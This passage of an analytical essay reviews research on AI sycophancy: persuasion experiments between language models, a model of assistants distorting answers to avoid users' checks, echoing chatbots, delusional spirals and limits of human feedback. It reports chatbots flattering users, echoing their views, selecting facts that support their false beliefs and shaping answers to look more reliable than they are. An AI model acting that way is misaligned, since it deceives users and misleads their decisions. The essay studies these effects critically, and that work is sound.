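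*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, by Cheng and You (2025), is closer to real conversation. A sender model tried to move a receiver model towards a given claim on a controversial topic, using 475 cases from four collections of human arguments. The receiver, Llama-3.1-8B, gave its stance on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). The average movement towards the sender's side was:

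| Sender | After one message | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |

Single messages did little, and the stronger models gained most from a longer exchange, though these senders are now old models. The effect also depended on the receiver. A single message from DeepSeek-R1 moved Mistral-7B by 1.48 points, more than six times as far as it moved Llama.

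Cheng and You also trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, by rewarding it for each shift in the receiver's stance. Its average gain over three rounds rose from 0.21 to 0.38. It was trained only with Llama-3.1-8B as the receiver, but the improvement carried over to Mistral-7B, where its gain rose from 1.34 to 1.67 with the better of two training algorithms.

Cheng and You see signs that the models behave as the theory predicts. Gains were generally larger when the receiver started with medium or high confidence in the claim, and the theory predicts that persuasion works best at intermediate beliefs. Larger models also varied their messages more as a conversation went on, which Cheng and You interpret as the models adapting what they revealed. But similarity of wording is a weak substitute for mutual information, because a model can make the same point in new words or reveal a decisive fact in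 a sentence that hardly differs from the last one.

A more serious problem with reading these results as Bayesian persuasion is that some of the shifts may be too large. The beliefs of a receiver who understands the sender's policy must average to the prior. Her average stance can still rise, because each stance covers a range of beliefs and the sender can aim for the lowest belief in a range. But if the seven stances cover equal ranges, the concave envelope is always less than one point above her starting stance, and DeepSeek-R1's shifts were 1.27 points with Llama and 1.48 with Mistral.

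This probably happened because the receivers were too trusting. In Cheng and You's set-up, the receiver sees the message but not the policy behind it, so the second part of commitment is missing, as it is for most chatbot users. A check with 45 people found Llama's changes of stance reasonable in direction and size. But those people judged individual conversations, and a receiver can respond sensibly to each argument without accounting for the fact that the sender would have argued for its side anyway.

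## Why users' habits of checking can reward agreement

In the models so far, flattery benefits the assistant's side because it wants something from the user, such as a bigger investment or another submission. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, describe a company that gains nothing directly when its assistant agrees with users. The company only wants the assistant to look as reliable in the user's field as advertised. They prove that this goal alone can produce sycophancy if users check surprising answers more often than expected ones.

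Suppose the baker asks what monthly profit her bakery would make. She expects $2,000, give or take $1,000. The company advertises how well its model does at mathematics, but she can infer little from that about how well it answers questions about bakeries. So she doesn't know whether the answer she gets comes from a model as precise as advertised or from a weaker one.

### Why a weak model exaggerates

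In Cheng and Reshidi's model, all uncertainty follows bell curves. The assistant knows what the user expects, treats it as a sound prior, and sees a noisy signal of the truth. Its best estimate is

prior + β × (signal − prior)

where β is its precision, between 0 and 1. The weaker model's *domain precision*, β_L, is below the *advertised precision*, β_H. Take 0.5 and 0.9. If the signal points to $4,000, the weaker model's best estimate is $3,000, while a model as good as advertised would say $3,800.

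The company fixes a rule for turning the weaker model's estimates into answers, and the user knows the rule. Cheng and Reshidi compare each answer with the model's best estimate, which already gives the baker's own view its due weight. They call an answer *sycophantic* if it is closer to the prior than the best estimate is, and *exaggerated* if it is farther away. With a best estimate of $3,000, an answer of $2,800 is sycophantic and $3,300 is exaggerated.

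A precise model relies less on the prior than a weak one does, so an answer far from the prior suggests a more precise model. Suppose she thinks the two models equally likely and both report honestly. An answer of exactly $2,000 lowers her confidence that she is using the advertised model to 43%, and an answer of $4,000 raises it to 82%. A weak model would therefore look stronger by exaggerating than by agreeing with her.

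### What each answer costs the company

The company wants the user's log odds that she has the advertised model to be as high as possible on average. Cheng and Reshidi show that this means minimizing

L = D(Q‖P_H) + D₀ E[α] + E[α(r − t)²] / 2v_H

Here t is how far the model's best estimate is from the prior, r is how far its answer is from the prior, and α is the chance that the user checks the answer and learns the truth. All logarithms are natural.

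The KL divergence D(Q‖P_H) compares the distribution of the weak model's answers, Q, with that of the advertised model's, P_H. Honest answers from the weak model have a standard deviation of $707, compared with $949 for the advertised model. The baker sees only one answer, but because she knows the rule, she knows how often it produces each answer.

The middle term is the cost of being checked, which even an honest weak model pays. The truth typically lies $707 from its estimates but only $316 from the advertised model's. The average cost per check is

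D₀ = ½[(1−β_L)/(1−β_H) − 1 − ln((1−β_L)/(1−β_H))] = ½(5 − 1 − ln 5) ≈ 1.20

so a check typically divides her odds by about 3.3. The last term is the extra cost of distortion when she checks. It is larger when v_H, the variance of the truth around the advertised model's answers, is small.

Suppose she checks a fixed share a of answers, whatever they say. Theorem 1 states that the company's only optimal rule then multiplies every departure from the prior by a factor k, which is always above 1 and falls as a rises. The factor solves

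1/k − (β_L/β_H)k = [aβ_L/(1−β_H)](k − 1)

With no checking, the right side is zero and k = √(0.9/0.5) ≈ 1.34, which raises the standard deviation from $707 to $949. If she checks every answer, the equation becomes 1/k − 0.556k = 5(k − 1), and k ≈ 1.07. An assistant whose best estimate is $3,000 therefore says about $3,340 if she never checks and $3,070 if she always does.

The table shows the company's loss per answer when she checks everything:

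| Rule | Answers look different | Cost of checks | Cost of distortion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 0.072 | 1.195 | 0 | 1.267 |
| Stretch by 7% | 0.045 | 1.195 | 0.012 | 1.252 |
| Stretch by 34% | 0 | 1.195 | 0.292 | 1.487 |

The best distortion reduces the company's loss by only 0.015, or about 1%. Even without checks, honesty adds just 0.072 to its loss per answer, so an honest weak model could give about 40 answers before the baker's odds fell by a factor of 20. The harm to the baker is also modest. If she takes the 34% stretch literally, her typical error rises from $707 to $747. The rule keeps different estimates distinct, so she could undo the stretch completely if she knew which model she had.

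### When surprising answers attract checks

Now suppose the baker accepts answers she expected and looks up those that surprise her. Cheng and Reshidi call checking *surprise-based* if its probability never falls as an answer moves away from the prior. Since every check hurts a weak model, answers near the prior become safer. The company no longer tries to match the advertised model's answers as they are. It aims for a distribution that gives less weight to answers she is likely to check:

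g(y) ∝ p_H(y) exp(−D₀α(|y|))

With precisions of 0.5 and 0.9, an answer she is certain to check gets 30% of the weight it would have if she never checked it. Suppose she almost never checks answers within $500 of her expectation and almost always checks the rest. In the advertised model, 40% of answers fall within that range, compared with 52% in an honest weak model. The company's new target is 69%, so it has to move some answers towards her expectation.

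By Theorem 2, every optimal rule in this case is sycophantic some of the time if, for some distance, the new target puts more answers within that distance of the prior than honest reporting does. With these two precisions, a rise in checking meets this condition if it is steep enough and exceeds about 25 percentage points, for example from 70% for expected answers to 100% for surprising ones.

Theorem 3 holds the domain precision and the checking habit fixed and raises the advertised precision. Take any closed, bounded range of estimates, not including the prior itself, over which checking strictly rises with surprise. Once the advertised precision is high enough, every optimal rule is sycophantic throughout that range. The reason is that the company's problem approaches a simpler one, which is to choose each answer to minimize

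α(|r|) × [v_L + (r − t)²]

where v_L is the variance of the truth around the weak model's best estimate. Suppose the baker checks 20% of answers that match her expectation, plus 2 percentage points for every $100 of surprise. For a best estimate of $3,000, the product is lowest at an answer of about $2,860. Moving the answer a little towards the prior reduces the chance of a check in proportion to the move, but the added error grows only with its square.

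The same rule can make some answers sycophantic and others exaggerated. In one of Cheng and Reshidi's numerical examples, the precisions are 0.3 and 0.97, and checking rises from zero to 25%. The best rule is sycophantic for about 85% of estimates and exaggerates the most surprising ones.

They also prove that honest reporting is never exactly optimal, however users check, though it can come very close. With precisions of 0.5 and 0.9, suppose the baker checks 9% of answers that are $500 from her expectation and 37% of those $1,000 away, with the rate rising as the square of the distance until it reaches 100%. The pull towards the prior then almost cancels the pull away from it, and no distortion can save the company more than 0.006 per answer.

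### Differences between topics

At a fixed advertised precision, the theory predicts that sycophancy is rare at both extremes of domain precision and most common somewhere in between. Checks do little harm to a model that is nearly as good as advertised, and its small remaining distortion is exaggeration. When a model has almost no information, its honest answers all lie close to the prior, so the company has to spread them out. Raising the advertised precision towards 1 makes almost every answer sycophantic, as long as users are always more likely to check a more surprising answer.

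Cheng and Reshidi also predict how far answers move relative to the usual spread of the model's honest estimates. If the advertised precision is high enough and users scrutinize comparable surprises equally, answers move further on topics with lower domain precision, β_L. The movement increases with the ratio (1−β_L)/β_L, which is 1 when β_L is 0.5 and 4 when β_L is 0.2.

Lower domain precision can make sycophancy rarer or more severe, so these predictions are hard to test without measuring both precisions. Cheng and Reshidi cite a benchmark in which models adopted a user's wrong answer more often in international law than in elementary mathematics. The result fits their theory, but it also fits honest updating, since a model that has less information about law should give the user's opinion more weight.

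### Older models of experts who conform

In 2006 the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro reached an apparently opposite result, that a source seems more reliable when its reports match its audience's prior beliefs. In their model a report names one of two states. Suppose seven bakery plans in ten are viable. A perfect source says "viable" 70% of the time. A source that is right 80% of the time says it only 62% of the time if it reports honestly, so it must say "viable" more often to resemble the perfect source.

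In both models, the low-quality source imitates the better one. If it reported honestly, its noise would make it contradict the prior too often on yes/no questions, but on numerical estimates it would allow for that noise and stay too close to the prior. If both theories are right, concern for reputation alone should make an assistant conform when asked whether a bakery will survive and exaggerate when asked how much it will earn.

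*Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) studies experts who can't commit to a rule and whose evaluator always learns the truth later. Suppose a consultant predicts whether her client's bakery will survive. She is right 80% of the time on average, and the client will judge her by what happens. She can be honest only if the prior chance of survival is between 20% and 80%. If it is 10% and she sees a good sign, survival is still only 31% likely, so predicting failure is better for her reputation. She would also predict failure after a bad sign, so the client learns nothing from her prediction.

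When the evidence can take a continuous range of values, Ottaviani and Sørensen find that complete honesty is impossible outside special cases. How the expert is tempted to distort her report depends on what the evaluator expects to hear. If the evaluator expects the expert's raw evidence, the expert leans towards the prior, because extreme evidence looks like noise. If the expert knows her own ability and the evaluator expects her best estimate, the expert exaggerates. In Cheng and Reshidi's analysis, the company likewise knows how precise its model is on each topic, which a real developer may not.

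If nobody later checks the truth, the evaluator may have only her own opinion to judge by. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, shows that workers then have a reason to conform to their supervisor's opinion. *Why Yes Men* explains that a boss who wants a careful estimate can only reward the worker for coming close to the boss's own rough guess. The worker therefore puts effort into finding out that guess, so the boss should hide it. The essay objects that real bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions clear. Chatbot users often do the same when they put their view in the question.

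### Do people check what surprises them?

The evidence that users check in this way is weak. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American AI users and found that 39 never checked answers, 14 always did, and the rest checked sometimes. High stakes prompted 38.9% to check. On average, respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that they checked only when information seemed obviously false.

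In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tracked the browsing of 199 people who answered six factual questions with a chatbot's help. Whether people checked depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as their trust in chatbots, rather than on the answer. Some always checked and others never did. If half of all users always check, half never do and the company can't tell them apart, its best rule is the same as for a constant checking rate of 50%. With precisions of 0.5 and 0.9, that rule is to exaggerate by 11% and never flatter.

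But the questions were obscure, such as which country has the most forest per person, so few participants can have had firm expectations for an answer to contradict. Yazan and colleagues didn't measure surprise, and they cite earlier work in which people failed to check results that confirmed their beliefs. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found no significant difference in how often people checked right and wrong answers when the interface showed no uncertainty. With one type of uncertainty display, people reported searching the internet after 51% of wrong answers and 40% of right ones. Such displays might weaken the reward for agreement if they lead people to check doubtful answers instead of surprising ones.

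Checking surprising answers more often isn't always rational, either. If both models report honestly and the baker cares only about the accuracy of her estimate, a surprising answer is more likely to come from the better model and needs less checking. Cheng and Reshidi show that checking surprising answers more makes sense if the stakes rise fast enough with how surprising the answer is. For example, a manager might be blamed for an error only when it led her to abandon the existing plan.

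### Known rules and other motives

Few users know an assistant's reporting rule. If the baker wrongly assumes that even a weak model reports honestly, the incentive to exaggerate grows. With precisions of 0.5 and 0.9 and every answer checked, the best stretch rises from 7% to 12.5%. If she randomly checks fewer than one answer in nine, bolder answers always look better and the stretch has no limit. A real scale would impose a limit. For example, a probability can't exceed 100%. The proof that honesty is never optimal uses the unlimited range of the bell curves.

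Real users may also judge reliability differently from Cheng and Reshidi's user, who would take agreement as a mild sign of a weak model. In the experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people trusted sycophantic models more. Those experiments concerned personal conflicts rather than numerical estimates, but they suggest that agreement directly brings companies trust and engagement. Preference training could then produce sycophancy even if nobody checked anything.

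### Telling the explanations apart

Researchers could test the central assumption by recording what users expect, randomly varying how far an answer departs from those expectations, and counting how often users check the answer. If users check equally often regardless of the size of the departure, the theory predicts exaggeration, and sycophancy in real assistants must have another cause.

A laboratory experiment could test the company's side. It could build on *Looking into Crystal Balls*, in which Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani had people send reports to evaluators, who then compared the reports with the truth. As theory predicts, the senders were more honest when the state was more uncertain and when evaluators expected honesty. In the new experiment, evaluators could check some senders at a constant rate and others only when their reports were surprising. Researchers could also train copies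 of a language model against simulated users with each habit. The theory predicts that constant checking produces exaggeration, and that checking produces sycophancy if it rises steeply enough with surprise. Researchers must compare the model's answers with its own best estimate, because an answer close to the user's view may be honest.

Shapira and colleagues found that models follow a user's false claim about as often when only a private grader sees the answer as when the user does. This doesn't refute the theory, because the company sets the rule in training, and the model need not react to the chance of a check in each conversation.

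Another test could separate what users believe from what they hope. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), the AI simply has a preference for leaning the user's way. Users who know its average lean can correct for it, while those who underestimate it are misled. Suppose a baker expects to lose money but hopes for a profit, and the evidence suggests that she will break even. An assistant whose aim is to please her will predict the profit she hopes for, while one whose aim is to avoid a check will predict the loss she expects.

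## How much a user can learn from an assistant that sometimes echoes

An assistant may echo its user for strategic reasons, as in Cheng and Reshidi's model, or because training rewarded agreement. Either way, the user loses information, and a small example shows how much.

Suppose 1,000 bakers each tell an assistant that they think their plan is viable, and half of them are right. The assistant's honest verdict is right 90% of the time. But for half the bakers, picked at random, it just repeats their view. (*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) describes a language model's answers with the same kind of mixture.)

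The assistant agrees with 750 bakers. It echoes 500 of them and gives the other 250 its honest approval, 225 for viable plans and 25 for hopeless ones it misjudges. Of the 750 plans, 475 are viable, so agreement should raise a baker's confidence from 50% to 63%. A baker who assumes every answer is honest raises it to 90%.

The assistant disagrees with the other 250 bakers, 225 of whom have hopeless plans. Echoed answers always agree with the baker, so disagreement is exactly as reliable as it would be from a fully honest assistant. A baker who gets it should cut their confidence in the plan to 10%.

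A disagreeing answer therefore gives her 0.53 bits and an agreeing one only 0.05. The average is 0.17 bits, compared with 0.53 from an assistant that never echoes. If λ is the share of answers that are echoes, her view is right after agreement with probability (0.9 + 0.1λ)/(1 + λ):

| Answers that are echoes | Her view is right, if it agrees | Her view is right, if it disagrees | Answers that disagree | Bits per answer |
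|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 10% | 50% | 0.53 |
| 25% | 74% | 10% | 38% | 0.31 |
| 50% | 63% | 10% | 25% | 0.17 |
| 75% | 56% | 10% | 13% | 0.07 |
| 100% | 50% | never happens | 0% | 0 |

When half the answers are echoes and the user can't tell which, she loses two thirds of the information. If the assistant marked its echoes, she would get 0.27 bits. She can get the same amount by asking in two separate conversations, saying in one that she believes in the plan and in the other that she doubts it. Half the time both conversations give the same verdict, which must be the honest one. Otherwise each answer matches the view she gave, and she learns nothing. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, recommend a similar test for sycophancy. If she keeps her view to herself, the assistant has nothing to echo and she gets the full 0.53 bits.

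### Twenty answers, two conclusions

Suppose a baker with a hopeless plan returns every week with new figures and always says she thinks the plan is viable. If half of the assistant's answers are echoes, it agrees with her 55% of the time. Over 20 weeks, she typically hears 11 agreements and 9 disagreements.

If the user thinks the assistant is always honest, each agreement multiplies her odds that the plan will work by 9, and each disagreement divides them by 9. Because she gets two more agreements than disagreements, she ends up 99% sure that a hopeless plan will work. If she knows the assistant sometimes echoes her, an agreement multiplies her odds by only 1.7, while a disagreement still divides them by 9, so she gives the plan about one chance in a million.

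The trusting baker would eventually learn the truth if fewer than 44% of the answers were echoes. Above that rate, the assistant agrees with a hopeless plan more often than it disagrees, so further answers make her more confident in the plan.

### A model of delusional spirals

Some people have become convinced of outlandish things during long conversations with chatbots. Eugene Torres, for example, an accountant with no history of mental illness, came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, asked whether this could happen to someone who reasons perfectly.

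In their model, a user wants to know whether a statement H is true, for instance that vaccines are safe. H is in fact true, and she starts at even odds. Each round has four steps:

1. She states an opinion, choosing "true" or "false" with the probabilities she currently gives them.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts. Each supports the truth with probability 0.6 and the false view with probability 0.4.
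3. The chatbot reports one fact. With probability 1 − π it picks one at random and reports it accurately. With probability π it makes whatever claim most supports the opinion she just stated, even if it has to invent the claim.
4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

The chatbot's only goal is to validate the user's latest opinion. A *naive* user believes that π is zero. An *informed* user knows how the chatbot works but not the value of π. She starts by treating all values of π as equally likely and learns about π and H together.

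Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of 11 values of π. They called a spiral "catastrophic" if the user became at least 99% sure of the false view.

For a naive user, each claim changes the odds by a factor of 1.5, so she reaches 99% confidence in the false view once she has heard 12 more claims for it than against it. With an impartial chatbot, this happens in fewer than 1% of conversations. The rate is significantly higher even at π = 0.1, and it reaches 50% at π = 1, where the chatbot's claims reflect only her own opinions.

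Chandra and colleagues also tested a chatbot that invented claims at random, without regard to the user's opinion. It caused fewer spirals than the sycophantic chatbot at every π above zero, so the extra spirals must come from the feedback between her opinion and the chatbot's claims. Once she is nearly sure of the false view, a sycophantic chatbot supports it more often than not if π is above one sixth, while at lower rates a spiral requires some bad luck.

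They suggest 50% to 70% as a rough estimate of a realistic π, based on the 2025 benchmark SycEval. That is probably too high for this purpose, because only 14.7% of SycEval's cases were changes from a correct answer to a wrong one, and the models it tested are now old.

### Spirals built from true facts

Banning invented claims only partly protects users. Chandra and colleagues' *factual* sycophant can report only facts it has actually drawn, but it picks the one that best supports the user's opinion. Naive users spiralled less often with it than with the chatbot that could invent facts, but still significantly more often than with an impartial one, even at π = 0.1.

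When a user states the false view, a chatbot with π = 1 can back her up in 64% of rounds, because that is how often at least one of the two facts it can choose from supports that view. An impartial chatbot would do so in 40%. With the π = 1 chatbot, a naive user who gives the truth less than a 29% chance will, on average, move further away from it.

A user who knew that π was 1 could correct for the selection. She would treat a fact in favour of her false view as changing the odds by a factor of 1.3 instead of 1.5, and a fact against it as changing them by a factor of 2.25, because the chatbot reports a fact against her view only when it has none in favour. As in the bakery example, she learns more when the chatbot disagrees with her than when it agrees.

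### How a perfect Bayesian can be misled

The phrase "ideal Bayesian" covers two different situations here. The naive user applies Bayes' rule correctly to a false assumption about the chatbot. The rule doesn't protect her, because it combines her assumptions with the evidence without checking the assumptions.

The informed user, whose assumptions are correct, spiralled much less often. But with the inventing chatbot, her rate of spiralling was still significantly above the impartial baseline for π between 0.1 and 0.5. The rate fell once π reached 0.6, because constant agreement reveals the chatbot's sycophancy. With the factual chatbot, her rate kept rising with π and was significantly above the baseline from π = 0.2. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selected facts are harder to detect than invented ones. A factual sycophant sometimes has to contradict her, which makes it look impartial.

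Only bad luck can mislead the informed user, and there is a limit to how often it can happen. If she starts from even odds, she can become 99% sure of the false view only after a conversation that is at least 99 times as probable if that view is true as if it is false. The probabilities of all such conversations add up to at most 1 if the view is true, so they add up to at most 1/99 if it is false. She therefore spirals at most about 1% of the time, averaged over the values of π she considers possible, though the rate can be higher at particular values.

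So the result for informed users is much weaker than the one for naive users, though 1% of a very large number of users is still a lot of people. A person who ignored the chatbot altogether would never spiral, so the ideal users are not quite the upper bound on human robustness that Chandra and colleagues describe.

### Examples chosen to fit a hypothesis

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, reach a similar conclusion in a different way. In their analysis, a user tells a chatbot her hypothesis, and the chatbot replies with examples drawn as if the hypothesis were true. She assumes the examples are a fair sample of the world.

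Suppose many bakers wonder whether their customers come mainly for bread or for cakes, and each gives bread a 60% chance. If the answer is bread, 80% of customers' stories would be about bread, and if it is cakes, 20% would. Each baker tells the chatbot one answer, and the chatbot draws a story as if that answer were true. On average, bakers who name bread end up 74% sure of bread, and those who name cakes go from 40% to 61% sure of cakes. Both groups become more confident on average in the answer they named, whichever answer is true.

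Batista and Griffiths prove that the average belief across users nevertheless stays the same. If 60% of the bakers name bread and 40% name cakes, the average confidence in bread is still 60%. The proof assumes that users name hypotheses in proportion to their beliefs. If all the bakers named the more likely hypothesis, the average would rise to 74%. This would leave them worse off, because the stories would still contain no information about the customers.

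The experiment used a version of a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Each of 557 participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to find the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. An AI agent based on GPT-5.1 then supplied two more sequences. In each of three rounds, participants stated a rule and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100.

| How the AI chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
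|---|---|---|
| To fit the participant's rule | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| To break the participant's rule | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| From a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| With no instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

In a fifth condition, a prompt told the AI to be enthusiastic and make participants feel intelligent, and 11.8% found the rule.

Every sequence followed the true rule, including those chosen to please, so the first condition is a real example of a factual sycophant. Among participants who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points when the sequences fitted their guess and fell by 15.8 points when the sequences contradicted it.

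The evidence on discovery is less clear. The difference between 8.4% and 14.1% was not statistically significant, and the ordinary chatbot did significantly worse than the rule-breaking one only on a one-sided test (p = 0.043). The large gap between the ordinary chatbot and the random list was significant, but that comparison was exploratory. More people also dropped out of the random condition, where 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the rule-fitting condition. If confused participants were more likely to leave, the random condition's 29.5% discovery rate is somewhat too high, though dropouts are unlikely to explain a fivefold gap.

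The random list probably worked best because it was independent of what participants believed. Even the rule-breaking AI tailored its sequences to their guesses.

### Which assumption does the work

The number puzzle shows that how much a user should learn from an example depends on how she thinks the assistant chose it. Suppose all the numbers lie between 2 and 20, and a participant guesses "even numbers going up by two". Eight sequences fit that rule, while 1,000 fit "any even numbers". If she thinks the AI drew 8-10-12 at random from the sequences that obey the true rule, that sequence is 125 times as likely under her narrow rule as under the broad one, and she should become far more confident in her guess. But if she knows the AI picked it to fit her guess, it is equally likely under both rules and should not change her confidence.

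A user's false model of the assistant does lasting damage only if she lacks enough outside evidence. The trusting baker with the hopeless plan hears 11 agreements in 20 answers. If she also gets independent opinions that are right 90% of the time, one for every eight answers from the assistant is enough to stop her drifting towards the false view. With more than that, she will eventually reach the truth, even though she still believes the assistant is honest.

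Ghosh and colleagues find something similar in a model where a user's belief, measured in log odds, changes continuously. The strength of the feedback is the assistant's tendency to echo multiplied by the user's love of flattery. When it exceeds a threshold, the user settles into one of two stable beliefs. Strong enough genuine evidence can push her out of the false one, but evidence that the assistant selects to suit her strengthens the feedback. Ghosh and colleagues assume these effects rather than deriving them from Bayes' rule or fitting them to data, so the model illustrates the idea but doesn't test it.

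Asking repeatedly can help a user who understands how the assistant answers, but it increases the error of one who doesn't. Suppose the baker asks about the same figures in three separate conversations, and the assistant agrees each time. If she treats the answers as three independent opinions, she will be 99.9% sure of the plan. If she knows that all three come from one underlying verdict and that each has an even chance of being an echo, she should be 81% sure. More agreement would bring her closer to 90% but never past it, because by the data processing inequality, repeating an opinion can't add evidence about the plan.

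All this suggests telling users that assistants echo. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested such a warning in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some saw a banner saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning slightly lowered their trust in the chatbot but did not significantly change how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends.

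The result doesn't show that warnings have no effect. For how right people felt, the margins of error still allow a reduction larger than the smallest one Ibrahim and colleagues considered meaningful. The banner also gave no echo rate, so nobody could have worked out how much to discount. (On the effects of flattery itself, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* is more reassuring about people's choices.)

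General distrust may even backfire. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) shows that a Bayesian who doubts a source can treat unwelcome evidence as a sign that the source is faulty, and so discount it. Users of an echoing assistant would then discount its most reliable answers, the ones that disagree with them. It would be better to warn users to distrust the assistant's agreement but take its disagreement seriously.

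### Logs from people who were harmed

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 people's conversations with chatbots, mostly GPT-4o. The chatbots showed at least one marker of sycophancy in more than 70% of their messages. In 37.5% of their messages, they attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas.

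We can't use these figures to estimate how often chatbots cause delusions, because of how the cases were chosen. The users had reported harm, many through a support group, and Moore and colleagues left out logs without signs of delusion, which excluded any cases in which a chatbot flattered someone who stayed sensible. They also had no comparison group of ordinary users, so the same markers might be common in harmless conversations. One marker, summarising what the user has just said, appeared in 36.3% of chatbot messages and is often good practice.

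A much broader sample suggests severe cases are rare. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found severe potential for distorting the user's view of reality in fewer than one in 1,000. But they measured the potential for harm in single conversations, and a spiral may build up over many conversations.

The logs are more useful for studying how a spiral develops after it starts. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used logs from 19 users to estimate how much each delusional message raised the odds of later ones. A model in which users and chatbots influenced each other fit much better than one in which chatbots only echoed users. Users had a strong but brief effect on chatbots, while chatbots' effect on users was weaker but lasted longer.

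The largest average effect was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. They roughly tripled the odds that a chatbot message would endorse a delusion, whereas the user's messages raised those odds by about a quarter. Chandra and colleagues' chatbot isn't affected by its earlier messages, since it responds only to the user's latest opinion and two new facts. Real chatbots may therefore keep a delusion going even after the user begins to doubt it. But Mehta and colleagues could observe only the order of messages, and a long-running delusional topic could produce much the same pattern.

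## Human feedback as a limited and biased source of information

During training, information also flows from people to the assistant. People rate or correct a model's answers, and the developer uses their feedback to change the model. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) argues that people can express only part of what they want, and that this keeps a model's errors above some minimum however much feedback the developer collects.

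### What one click can carry

In Cao's model, feedback passes through two stages. What a person wants, U, shapes their judgment, H, which shapes the visible feedback, Y, such as a click or a comment. Each stage can carry only so many bits, and by the data processing inequality the two together can carry no more than the lower of the two limits. Suppose the baker's judgment of a reply keeps 3 bits about what she wants, but she can only click thumbs up or thumbs down. Her feedback then carries at most 1 bit. If she instead writes a comment that could hold 5 bits, it carries at most 3 bits about what she wants, because her judgment kept only 3.

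Now suppose that what she wants is one of M equally likely targets, and that the model fails unless it picks the right one. With a total capacity of C bits, Fano's inequality gives

error rate ≥ 1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M

Ten yes/no preferences, such as whether a user likes figures or wants a second option, make 1,024 possible targets. With one bit of feedback, the lower bound on the model's error rate is 1 − 2/10, or 80%. The actual error rate is higher, at least 99.8%, because one bit lets the model choose between only two guesses.

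The formula also shows that feedback needs a capacity of at least 8 bits to bring the error rate down to 10% if there are 1,024 targets, and at least 17 bits if there are about a million. Cao concludes that a model meant to serve people with many different values needs much richer feedback.

The 80% floor depends on all-or-nothing scoring. Cao's general version multiplies the floor by the smallest penalty for a wrong pick, which can be tiny. Suppose the target is the correct ranking of six replies, and the penalty is the share of pairs the model puts in the wrong order. Two rankings may differ in only one pair out of 15, so the smallest penalty is 1/15, and with one bit of feedback the floor is about 5%.

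### Nine more clicks

Cao states that the floor does not depend on the number of labels. The formula contains no such number, but the proof covers only a single piece of feedback. A target is drawn at random, the person gives feedback on it once, and the model must answer. Labels on earlier targets don't help because each new target is independent of them.

If the target stays the same and the person answers several questions about it, the information can add up. With n answers whose errors are independent, the floor becomes 1 − (nC + 1)/log₂ M. For 1,024 targets and error-free yes/no answers:

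| Answers about the same target | Floor from the formula | Lowest error rate possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 40% | 96.9% |
| 8 | 10% | 75% |
| 9 | 0% | 50% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% |

With nine answers, the bound no longer limits how low the model's error rate can be, and ten well-chosen questions, one for each preference, identify the target. If the answers contained random errors, the developer would need more answers, but the model's error rate could still fall towards zero.

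Cao's version fits an assistant that must act after one click from a new user with her own wishes. Clicks from a million other people may show which wishes are common, but not which are hers. A similar limit applies when there is always something new to communicate. Nixon (2026), in *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication*, considers two agents with different amounts of memory. In one example, the agent with more memory can distinguish 781 kinds of history and the other only 289. If all kinds are equally common, the first agent must send about 1.4 bits at every step for the second to follow its intentions.

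In much of preference training, however, a developer can collect thousands of labels to teach a model one standard, such as warning people about rent they can't afford, so the floor for a single label is irrelevant.

A fixed target does have a permanent floor in one case, when the raters answer every question from the same incomplete impression of the standard. If that impression keeps only 3 of the 10 bits, then by the data processing inequality all their answers together reveal at most 3 bits, so the floor stays at 60% however many questions they answer. For example, if no rater notices that the rent is too high, more ratings won't reveal it. Cao's assumptions exclude this case because every label comes from a fresh judgment, but it is probably the more serious worry in practice.

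Cao also uses the limit to explain sycophancy. Capacity limits how much a model can learn from its labels about what people want. Once the model has learned all it can about that, further training can fit only whatever else the labels contain. This is plausible, but the rest may be harmless noise from careless clicks. Fitting it produces sycophancy only if people tend to reward agreement, so limited capacity alone isn't enough to explain sycophancy.

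### Two worlds and one set of labels

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, studies feedback that is biased on a small share of cases. The argument imagines two possible worlds that differ only in which answer is better in these "hard" cases. The developer collects n labels, each comparing two answers, and must choose a policy without knowing which world is the real one. For any method of choosing, the loss in the worse of the two worlds is at least

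(γ/4) exp(−nακ(ε)), where κ(ε) = 4ε artanh(2ε)

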